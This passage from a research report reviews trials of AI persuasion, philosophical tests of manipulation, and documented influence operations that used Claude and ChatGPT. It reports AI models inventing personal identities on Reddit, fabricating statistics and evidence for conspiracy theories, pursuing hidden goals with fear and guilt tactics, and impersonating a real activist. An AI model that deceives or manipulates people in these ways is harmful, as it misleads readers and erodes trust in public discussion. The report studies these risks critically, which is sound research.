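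People spent longer on the conversations than on the short message, read more text and could raise objections. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the model's responses to those objections.

The researchers tested the value of facts by randomly giving the models one of eight prompts. Models told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for models given a plain prompt to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by 1.37 points. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens, did worse than the plain prompt.

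The researchers also measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

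### Why the link is partly correlational

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the prompts, and their experiments show that telling a model to use facts usually made it more persuasive. They didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so the experiments don't prove that the additional claims were the reason. The same instruction may also make replies longer, more specific or more confident.

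The researchers avoided one source of bias by comparing prompts instead of individual conversations. Someone who is already open to persuasion may chat for longer and so read more claims, which would make the claims look more effective than they are. But with only eight prompts to compare, the estimated correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion was very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

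At 0.30 points per claim, the 5.6 claims in the average conversation would also account for only 1.7 of its 9.4 points of persuasion. Either the first few claims matter much more than later ones, or much of the effect comes from reasoning and other content that a fact-checker wouldn't count. Similarly, using a reward model to choose replies made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, enough to explain about 0.35 points.

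A more direct test is to stop the AI from using facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Belief fell by 10.9 points in ordinary conversations but by only 3.8 when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Costello and colleagues cite a similar result from Lin and colleagues, whose chatbots were far less persuasive about elections in Canada and Poland when they could not use facts.

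In another version, Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4 to keep its replies short. This halved their length and cut the number of claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7, but conspiracy belief still fell by 13.8 points. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have made the conversations 2.6 points less persuasive. The researchers instead estimated that they were 2.7 points more persuasive, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9. For conspiracy beliefs, at least, claims beyond a certain number seem to add little.

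### Campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the advertisements that campaigns already use. Its first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Conversations with four AI models added an average of 20.3 percentage points to the share of people who thought immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds added 13.5 points.

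The researchers also planned to compare chatbots with a video on the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They instead took the video's effect from an earlier study and adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. By this estimate, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points and the video's was 5.9. The immigration result is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots or a video in the same experiment.

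Even in that comparison, the chatbots had much more room to argue than the videos. They typically wrote 614 words per conversation, while a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150. The comparison also covers only how well each format persuades people who are already paying attention, and it is harder to get people's attention for a seven-turn chat than for a short video.

Chen and colleagues also tested the facts-and-evidence prompt from the British experiments and found no overall benefit. A second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants. Each participant assigned to a chatbot talked to one of four models, three of them newer, and the model argued against the participant's existing views. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved opinion.

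| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The estimates for individual models are imprecise, but the drop for GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the fact prompt in the first experiment, falling from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Conversations with more of this advice tended to change opinions more, while heavier use of named sources and numbers made no measurable difference. However, a model may suggest action because someone already sounds persuaded, so the advice may not have caused the change. The researchers rated how prominent sources and numbers were in each conversation rather than counting claims.

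Chen and colleagues also question the experiments that barred models from using facts, because the ban may make a model argue worse in other ways. Facts clearly help some models persuade, but telling a model to use more of them can backfire.

### Debaters and canvassers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found too little evidence to conclude that models and people differ overall in persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide a much stronger test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the latest version of the study of expert persuaders from the previous section. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The models had instructions to use facts.

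In three of the four experiments, the researchers measured changes in political opinion. The table gives the results in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Humans' persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

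The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then invited them back for coaching, and 43 accepted. Those 43 could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching improved their persuasive effect by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. The table gives a lead of 4.6 because that figure comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.

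The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People also rated the AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell nearly twice as far as ratings of how well the AI understood them.

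This experiment is better evidence for the role of information than a comparison of prompts, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the limited or the ordinary AI. But they changed the replies' length, speed and number of claims together. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points and its number of claims by 25, or 0.17 points per claim. That is well below the earlier 0.30, which fits the idea that later claims add less.

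The researchers can't say why replies with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply look like a strong case. More claims may also make it more likely that one of them matters to the reader. That would support the earlier suggestion that a model with room for many arguments has less need of a profile, but nobody has tested this explanation.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

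This result provides little evidence about whether facts were responsible, because the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve and did not test a version without such facts. In the petition experiments described earlier, facts about the issue changed attitudes but were the least effective way to get signatures. The canvassers also had to type, and people may persuade better in speech or face to face.

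### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first British study a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. At that rate, an initial 9-point change would shrink to 3 or 4 points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

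Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in political opinions. Costello and colleagues report that in their original 2024 experiments the effect was about the same size after two months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a political issue but seldom hear detailed evidence against a conspiracy theory, so they later encounter less that would change their minds back.

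### Answering a person's own reasons

The conspiracy experiments also show how persuasive a model can be when it answers what someone has just said. Costello and colleagues call these conversations "personalized", as do Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. However, the model had no profile of anyone's age, party or personality, so its replies were generic in that sense.

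The conversations worked about as well when Costello and colleagues presented them as a debate, warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, or told it to inform instead of persuade. Those comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so smaller ones are possible. Boissin and colleagues found similar reductions in belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests the effect doesn't depend on special trust in AI.

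None of these experiments tested whether addressing people's own reasons was essential. That would require a comparison with equally good evidence against the same theory, written without knowledge of why the person believed it. Separating this from tailoring to traits would take a trial with four kinds of reply:

| | No profile | Profile of traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees only the issue** | Standard argument | Argument tailored to traits |
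| **Model also sees the person's reasons** | Answer to the reasons | Answer to the reasons, tailored to traits |

The same model would have to write all four, at similar lengths and with similar numbers of claims. The profile would have to exclude the person's stated reasons, which the British experiments included in theirs. Comparing the rows would show the value of answering those reasons, and comparing the columns would show the value of the profile. *Dialogues on Democracy* came close to testing the bottom row. It added appeals to values to conversations about people's own election-fraud claims and found no significant gain.

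Based on the earlier estimate of 12,000 people per group, such a trial would need about 24,000 people, split among the four kinds of reply, to detect an average gain of 0.43 points from the profile. Testing whether a profile helps more when the model hasn't seen the person's reasons would take about four times as many people, if the profile's gains in the two rows differed by 0.43 points.

### A single reply on a forum

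A forum reply is usually short, and the person it answers may read it once and never respond. Costello and colleagues tested a similar situation in their second experiment, where GPT-5.2 either held a full conversation about a person's conspiracy theory or wrote a single message answering it. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Adjusted for people's initial beliefs, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%).

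This suggests that a single reply might also persuade people on r/ChangeMyView, since they too set out their view and their reasons first. However, the study's participants had agreed to take part and were paid to read the answer.

A short reply has room for only a few claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per chatbot message, compared with 0.70 in the British experiments, probably because it used a newer model. In the study of expert persuaders, the unrestricted AI made about one claim per 50 words. At that rate, a 226-word reply, the median length in the covert Reddit experiment, would contain four or five claims, far fewer than the 37 in a full conversation. The claims therefore have to be chosen carefully, and the reasons given in the post are the best guide for choosing them.

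Speed matters much less on a forum than in a live chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not let their human persuaders paste in text or type while they waited for an answer. A forum user can spend an evening looking up sources and write as much as they like, so a skilled and patient person might match the AI. Most people would probably still fall short, because even when limited to human length and speed, the AI moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as ordinary people did in the first experiment. An AI could also reply to every new post, which no human debater has time to do.

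## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

AI-written replies persuade people largely by making relevant factual claims, as good arguments often do. The claims may be false, the supposed writer may not exist, and readers may not know why they received one argument rather than another. So far, this report has used "manipulation" to mean influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Philosophers dispute both parts of that definition, and the dispute matters most for replies that use a profile of the reader but contain nothing false.

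### Tests for manipulation

Most philosophers agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but they have not agreed on a test for it. One proposed test is whether an influence bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), which also surveys several other tests, explains that this one is too strict if taken literally. It would exclude guilt trips, because people who give in to them have still thought about what to do.

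Robert Goodin ties manipulation to deception. Robert Noggle, Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill treat it more broadly as trickery, which can produce false beliefs, misplaced guilt or attention to the wrong thing. In Mills's version, the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential, but rejects it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield define it by the manipulator's hidden purpose instead. Neither test easily covers a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents can see both the influence and the purpose. Joel Rudinow's test, which is meant to cover such cases, is whether someone deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness. Michael Klenk argues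 that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method shows that person good reasons.

A truthful reply that uses a secret profile counts as manipulation under some of these tests but not others. Suppose the reply to the woman on the town forum gives correct figures for turf and tarmac. The model leads with cost only because it has inferred from her old posts that she is thrifty, and nobody tells her this.

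| Test | Is the reply manipulative? |
|---|---|
| Deception | No, because she comes to believe nothing false. |
| Trickery | Probably not, because cost is a real reason. It would be if the writer thought the saving trivial and hoped she would give it too much weight. |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the influence includes the choice of argument. She can see the argument but not why she got it. |
| Hidden purpose | No, because the reply openly tries to change her mind. |
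| Playing on a weakness | Only if her thrift is a weakness, such as anxiety about money, and not a considered view. |
| Carelessness | Yes, if the system chose the argument only because it was likely to work. |

The carelessness test is the hardest for automated persuasion to pass. A reward model will select a bad reason as readily as a good one if it predicts that both will persuade, so a system that relies on it is careless in Klenk's sense even when its reply happens to be sound. The test also doesn't require deciding whether software can have intentions, though other philosophers think that software without intentions can manipulate only in a looser sense.

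The hidden-influence test may classify too much persuasion as manipulation. A friend who knew the woman was thrifty would also lead with cost, and wouldn't explain why. But the woman knows what her friend knows about her. Her objection to the AI-written reply would then be to how the writer learned she was thrifty, not to the argument itself.

Under Alan Strudler's narrower version of the test, influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Researchers could check this by adding a note to some replies, explaining that a program had chosen the argument based on the person's old posts. If the replies persuaded just as well with the note, their effect did not depend on concealment. If they persuaded less, the concealment may have mattered, or the note may have annoyed people.

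Presenting only the true facts that support one side is another borderline case, as when the cost comparison leaves out the parking income the council would lose. Jones and Bergen think there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation here. For practical purposes, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that seems wrong and asking whether it is wrong. With AI-written replies, the obvious features to examine are false identities, false claims and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

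### False identity

A language model has no job, family or past, so a reply that appeals to its writer's experience misleads the reader. Jaidka and Ahmed measured how often this happened in the archive of 1,532 comments from the covert Reddit experiment. The supposed writer claimed an identity in 42.9% of the comments, and 46.1% referred to the identity of the reader or of some other group. In total, 67.2% used identity in some way, which means that about 22% did both.

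Appeals to personal experience were even more common, at 64.7%, because they don't require the writer to claim a particular identity. In one comment, the supposed writer worked in tech and had met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. Claims of formal credentials were rare, at 3.9%.

About three-quarters of the comments also referred to outside sources, such as laws or research reports. Readers can look those up, but they have no way to check an invented experience used as evidence, such as something an anonymous stranger claims to have seen at work.

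Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the comments. Two people checked 400 of the labels it gave for reasoning errors, such as generalising from a single anecdote, and agreed well with each other (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For identity, the researchers reviewed only 50 comments that the model had marked as using it and 50 that it had not, and found no systematic mistakes. For appeals to experience, they relied on an earlier validation of the same labelling scheme. The 64.7% figure is therefore less certain than it looks.

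The 46.1% figure includes mentions of groups such as teenagers and American tourists, whether or not the reader belonged to them, so it doesn't measure how often the models used a reader's profile. Because the archive doesn't show which comments were personalised, we also can't tell whether models with a profile were more likely to pose as someone like the reader.

Jaidka and Ahmed report that human commenters on the forum appeal to authority much less often than the AI comments did. The comparison relies on separate studies of different comments, and they say researchers still need to compare AI and human comments in the same threads. They also did not test whether comments with a claimed identity won more deltas, so the effect of the well-documented false identities on persuasion is unknown.

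### False claims

In the large British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Of the claims, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The prompt to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, but it also made models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The prompt also led GPT-4o to make many more claims, more than 25 per conversation. At 62% accuracy, roughly ten of those would be inaccurate, compared with about two under the other prompts.

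False claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary fact prompt, a difference that could be chance (P = 0.157). The P value implies a confidence interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so any persuasive benefit from fabrication is likely to be small. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

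The fabrication test was weak, though. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups read almost equally accurate arguments. A model that made many more false claims might have had a different effect.

Lying matters more when the aim is to make people believe something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When GPT-4o argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 22.8% of its claims were clearly false. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points, and 5.9% of its claims were clearly false. The same instruction made no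 significant difference when GPT-4o argued against the theories.

The researchers recruited people for these two experiments separately, so the comparison between them is not randomised, but the gap is large. The result probably differs from the British one because political questions usually have true facts on both sides, so a model can make a strong case without lying, whereas most conspiracy theories have little true evidence for them. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

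According to Jones and Bergen, people who realise they have been manipulated feel "played". The participants whom GPT-4o misled showed little sign of this at the time. They rated its arguments as stronger, more informative, less adversarial and no more biased than participants rated its arguments against a theory. Their belief in the theory fell below its starting level after the researchers revealed the deception and had the AI correct its false claims. Someone misled by a stranger on a forum would usually not get such a correction.

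### Combining a profile with invented statistics

A profile might also help a model choose which falsehood to tell. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, tested this on 33 people. Each person took part in six trials, debating a different version of GPT-4o mini in four and reading a short text in the other two. The topics included issues on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as limits on space tourism.

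One version of the debate used three copies of the model to combine a participant's profile with invented statistics. The first suggested how to approach the participant, based on details such as their age, job and personality. The second supplied statistics to fit that approach, which it was allowed to make up, and the third wrote the reply. For a teacher who valued free expression, the second copy cited a supposed survey in which 62% of social media users thought that moderation led to healthier discussion.

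| What participants saw | Moved towards the argument | Average shift on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, plain prompt | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Debate, invented statistics | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Debate, profile | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Debate, profile and invented statistics | 51.0% | 1.15 |
| Text by a human | 32.1% | 0.83 |
| Text by GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 0.72 |

Timm and colleagues emphasise the gap between 51% for the combined debate and 32% for the human-written text, but the two differ in author, format, personalisation and truthfulness. The plain debate is a better comparison. The combined version beat it by 8.3 percentage points, or about three of the 33 people. Each percentage in the table has a margin of error of about 17 points, and the interval for the difference runs from roughly −16 to 32 points if the groups are treated as independent. The experiment therefore provides very little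 evidence that the combination helped.

On their own, invented statistics made almost no difference, as in the British experiments, and the profile group did worse than the plain one. If the combined version really was more persuasive, that may be because its three copies planned each reply in private, which the model did not do in the other debates. Timm and colleagues suggest that planning helped it concentrate on one or two traits, but acknowledge that their design cannot separate the possible causes. The topics may matter too, since a striking statistic could sway someone with no settled view on space tourism more easily than someone who has argued about immigration for years.

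A clearer test would use the same planning process in every group and randomly vary only whether the model had a profile and whether its statistics were true.

### Finding people who are easier to mislead

A profile could be more useful for choosing victims than for writing replies. To show this, researchers would need evidence that some people are consistently easier to mislead, that a model can identify them from their posts, and that it can then exploit the weakness it finds.

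There is some evidence for the first step. In another of the conspiracy experiments, 7% of the people who heard arguments for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it after one conversation. But a large shift on one topic does not show that someone is easy to mislead in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that financial, social or emotional desperation may make people more vulnerable to pressure. People write online about debt, illness and loneliness, and a profiling system could collect those details. None of the trials described so far has tested whether such details predict who will believe a false political claim.

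Manipulative tactics do not reliably work better than ordinary argument, even when a model uses them often. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. For one group, they told Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal using tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read static cards.

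In conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Yet people in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or offered to donate. The instruction did increase some changes of belief in conversations about investments and food supplements, so the policy result may not hold elsewhere.

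People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned another group. These are only correlations. The model may, for instance, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The model had no profile of the participants, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues leave highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people to future research. Such attempts are hard to study, partly because researchers cannot ethically set out to harm participants. Even this trial used fictitious investment funds and supplements. A safer study could use people's old posts to predict who would believe a harmless falsehood, test the predictions on new participants and correct everyone afterwards. Until someone does this, the small average gain from personalisation offers limited reassurance, because it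 could hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

### Harms that remain without extra persuasion

An attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails, so personalised replies could still be wrong if better trials eventually show that personalisation adds nothing to persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues distinguish the harm in the attempt from the harm in its result. For example, someone who posts an invented story about surviving abuse deceives everyone who believes it, whether or not anyone changes their mind about the issue.

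Profiling takes away some of people's privacy even before the model writes a reply. The woman on the town forum wrote her old posts for other readers and other purposes. Whoever combines them into a profile can keep it, sell it or lose it to hackers, and wrong guesses about her may stay on record as easily as correct ones.

The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. In the case of the truthful reply, her view suggests that the argument about turf does not wrong the woman, but the secret profiling might.

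Sara Gilbert saw doubt about who is speaking as damage to the Reddit forum. That doubt also affects people who never receive an AI-written reply. Members rely on one another's accounts of being a nurse, a veteran or an immigrant, and after hundreds of invented accounts they have reason to doubt the next one, even if a real nurse wrote it.

Of these harms, only the loss of privacy requires personalisation. A model can invent a veteran or a statistic from the post alone.

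## Use in influence operations

The people running an influence operation can use a language model to invent hundreds of veterans, rather than the one a lone forum user might invent. They can have these personas argue the same case for months and hide who is paying. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies that found the operators among their own users, from leaked documents and from investigators who traced fake accounts. It can show what the operators did and roughly how far their posts spread, but not whether anyone changed their mind, because nobody compared the people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't.

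### What a language model changes

People running influence operations used to choose between bots and human staff. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that simple bots repeated themselves and conversed poorly, while staff wrote plausible replies but were slow and expensive. Neither could easily pass for many different ordinary people over a long period.

In 2024, Summerfield and colleagues expected language models mainly to make persuasive text of roughly human quality faster and cheaper to produce, rather than to improve the arguments. Trials have since found AI more persuasive than experts, but the influence operators exposed so far have mostly used it to produce more text.

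*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes nine influence operations. One person in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake local news sites. The agency had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, a crude form of tailoring to groups.

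Some operators kept their political doctrine, lists of banned words and rules for avoiding detection in files that the model reused across hundreds of sessions. This kept the output consistent, and the people producing it didn't need to coordinate or even know one another. Operators also used the model for office work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then asked it which staff to fire.

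### Persuading a reader and faking agreement

Suppose the neighbour who wants a garden behind the library controls thirty forum accounts. She could use one to write the woman a careful reply, or she could use all thirty to post short comments in favour of the garden over a week, each in a different voice. The comments might not change the woman's mind, but other forum readers might conclude that most of the town wants the garden, and those who disagree might decide not to say so.

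An influence operation that fakes agreement needs many accounts that seem independent of one another. Their arguments matter less, and a profile of the person being targeted is almost useless. If the operation uses thirty accounts, it needs details about each supposed writer so that they don't sound alike. The trials in earlier sections measured how one message or conversation changed the person who received it, not how seeing thirty strangers agree affects a bystander.

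Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November 2026, documents a network that seems to have worked mainly in this second way. More than 400 accounts, most of them posing as ordinary Americans, sided with the chipmaker Nvidia in the dispute over selling advanced AI chips to China. They posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit over a year. Model Republic traced them to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to find out who was behind the accounts.

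Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times to one person, Chris McGuire, a former US security official who campaigns for export controls. One told him he was "incredibly loud but no substance". Such replies are hardly attempts to persuade him, and nothing in them required a profile of him. They make more sense as a show of hostility meant for other readers. It is unclear whether a language model wrote them. Several accounts made the same point in nearly the same words, and a competent operator could have used a model to avoid this repetition.

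Fake accounts may express opinions that many real people hold. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial government clients, that complained in English about data centres raising household electricity bills. The operators posed as Americans and linked to genuine news stories. Many Americans had the same worry, so the deception concerned who was speaking and how many speakers there were.

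### Replies for paying clients

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the operation that most resembles a bot that argues in forums. A commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The accounts' messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that any government was involved.

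The operator gave each account a persona with its own political leanings. Claude looked at other people's posts and decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore them. It wrote any comments in the appropriate language. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, though nothing they posted went viral. The operator seems not to have wanted viral posts, and concentrated on promoting moderate views over a long period.

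These replies were mostly generic in the sense used here. Claude had the post it was answering and a profile of the supposed writer, but Anthropic does not report any profile of the reader. The number of real users is a count of people contacted, including anyone whose post received a "like".

### A false institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate scheme in which AI played a smaller part. ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong person's name.

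The operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any sign of this in its English. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts, as well as replies to real Substack users on a range of subjects. The replies responded to a particular person's post but were otherwise advertisements, usually ending with a request to follow the institute.

Typical posts got few views, but Telegram channels connected to the operation had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT's known contribution to several of these channels was a logo and summaries of their activity for the operators. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that operators usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. An operation's total audience can therefore be a poor measure of the audience for its AI-written text.

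### Conversations with named people

One operation in Anthropic's 2026 report combined profiles of particular people with live conversation. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's official media, but Anthropic could not verify how far, if at all, they were centrally directed.

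The operators copied the Telegram account of a real activist. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, told it that it was now him, and used it to discuss politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know they were not talking to him. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, they collected posts from over 500 channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

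This is the clearest documented case of AI-assisted political persuasion aimed at known individuals. Even so, Anthropic says only that the sorting was "likely" meant to help tailor messages, and the same made-up news headline went to more than 30 contacts at once. There is no report of whether the conversations changed anyone's views. If they did, the false identity may have mattered more than the profiles, because the contacts thought they were talking to someone they knew. No trial of personalisation has given a chatbot that advantage.

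### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, made bolder claims about reaching individuals. The evidence is 399 pages of internal documents that Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed in August 2025. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), GoLaxy began as part of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes the company as still affiliated with the academy. GoLaxy denies being affiliated with any government agency (The Wire China, *GoLaxy in the News*, 2025).

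GoLaxy claims in the documents that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can precisely target individual internet users, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Record reports that older campaigns targeted broad groups, such as single mothers in Michigan, while GoLaxy makes its personas for a single target. Goldstein and Benson argued in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that AI-driven propaganda of this kind is already in use and that GoLaxy may be preparing to expand into the United States.

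The reported campaigns are less exact than the sales claims. In its entry on the case, the AI Incident Database (2025) lists three:

- When Hong Kong's National Security Law came in during 2020, GoLaxy reportedly monitored 180,000 local Twitter accounts as part of an effort to counter the law's critics.
- In 2022 and 2023, it allegedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's Zero Covid policy.
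- Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it reportedly recommended messages that would weaken the governing party.

The Hong Kong campaign began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. As described, all three involve monitoring, amplification or advice, and none involves a tailored reply reaching a named person. Vanderbilt University (2025) writes that GoLaxy "apparently" deployed AI-driven propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of what its system could do. Companies can exaggerate their capabilities, as Cambridge Analytica did when it boasted about its data.

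### Rating how far an operation spreads

Investigators often rate operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the US think tank the Brookings Institution. The rating depends on how many platforms carry the material and whether it "breaks out", or spreads beyond the accounts and communities where the operators planted it. The table shows the categories and the ratings Anthropic and OpenAI gave in their 2026 reports.

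| Category | Meaning | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | Kenyan tweets; a Chinese campaign about US tariffs and technology |
| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it | LKM's news sites; a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections; the MEK-linked operation |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout | The false institute (lower end); Iranian state propaganda bodies; fake news for rural Bangladesh; a campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
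| Four | Mainstream media carry the material | Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Anthropic did not rate its ninth case, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor. The edited material appeared in outlets such as Sputnik and RT, which already had audiences.

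The companies don't seem to apply the middle categories the same way. OpenAI gave the false institute a low Three because it saw some signs of a real audience. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three after finding its videos on several channels, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. That is closer to the table's definition of a Two.

The only operation rated Four owes its rating more to radio broadcasting than to a language model. The operator's scripts aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017. Anthropic found that the widest real audiences came from state media, while most of the other material drew little or no genuine engagement.

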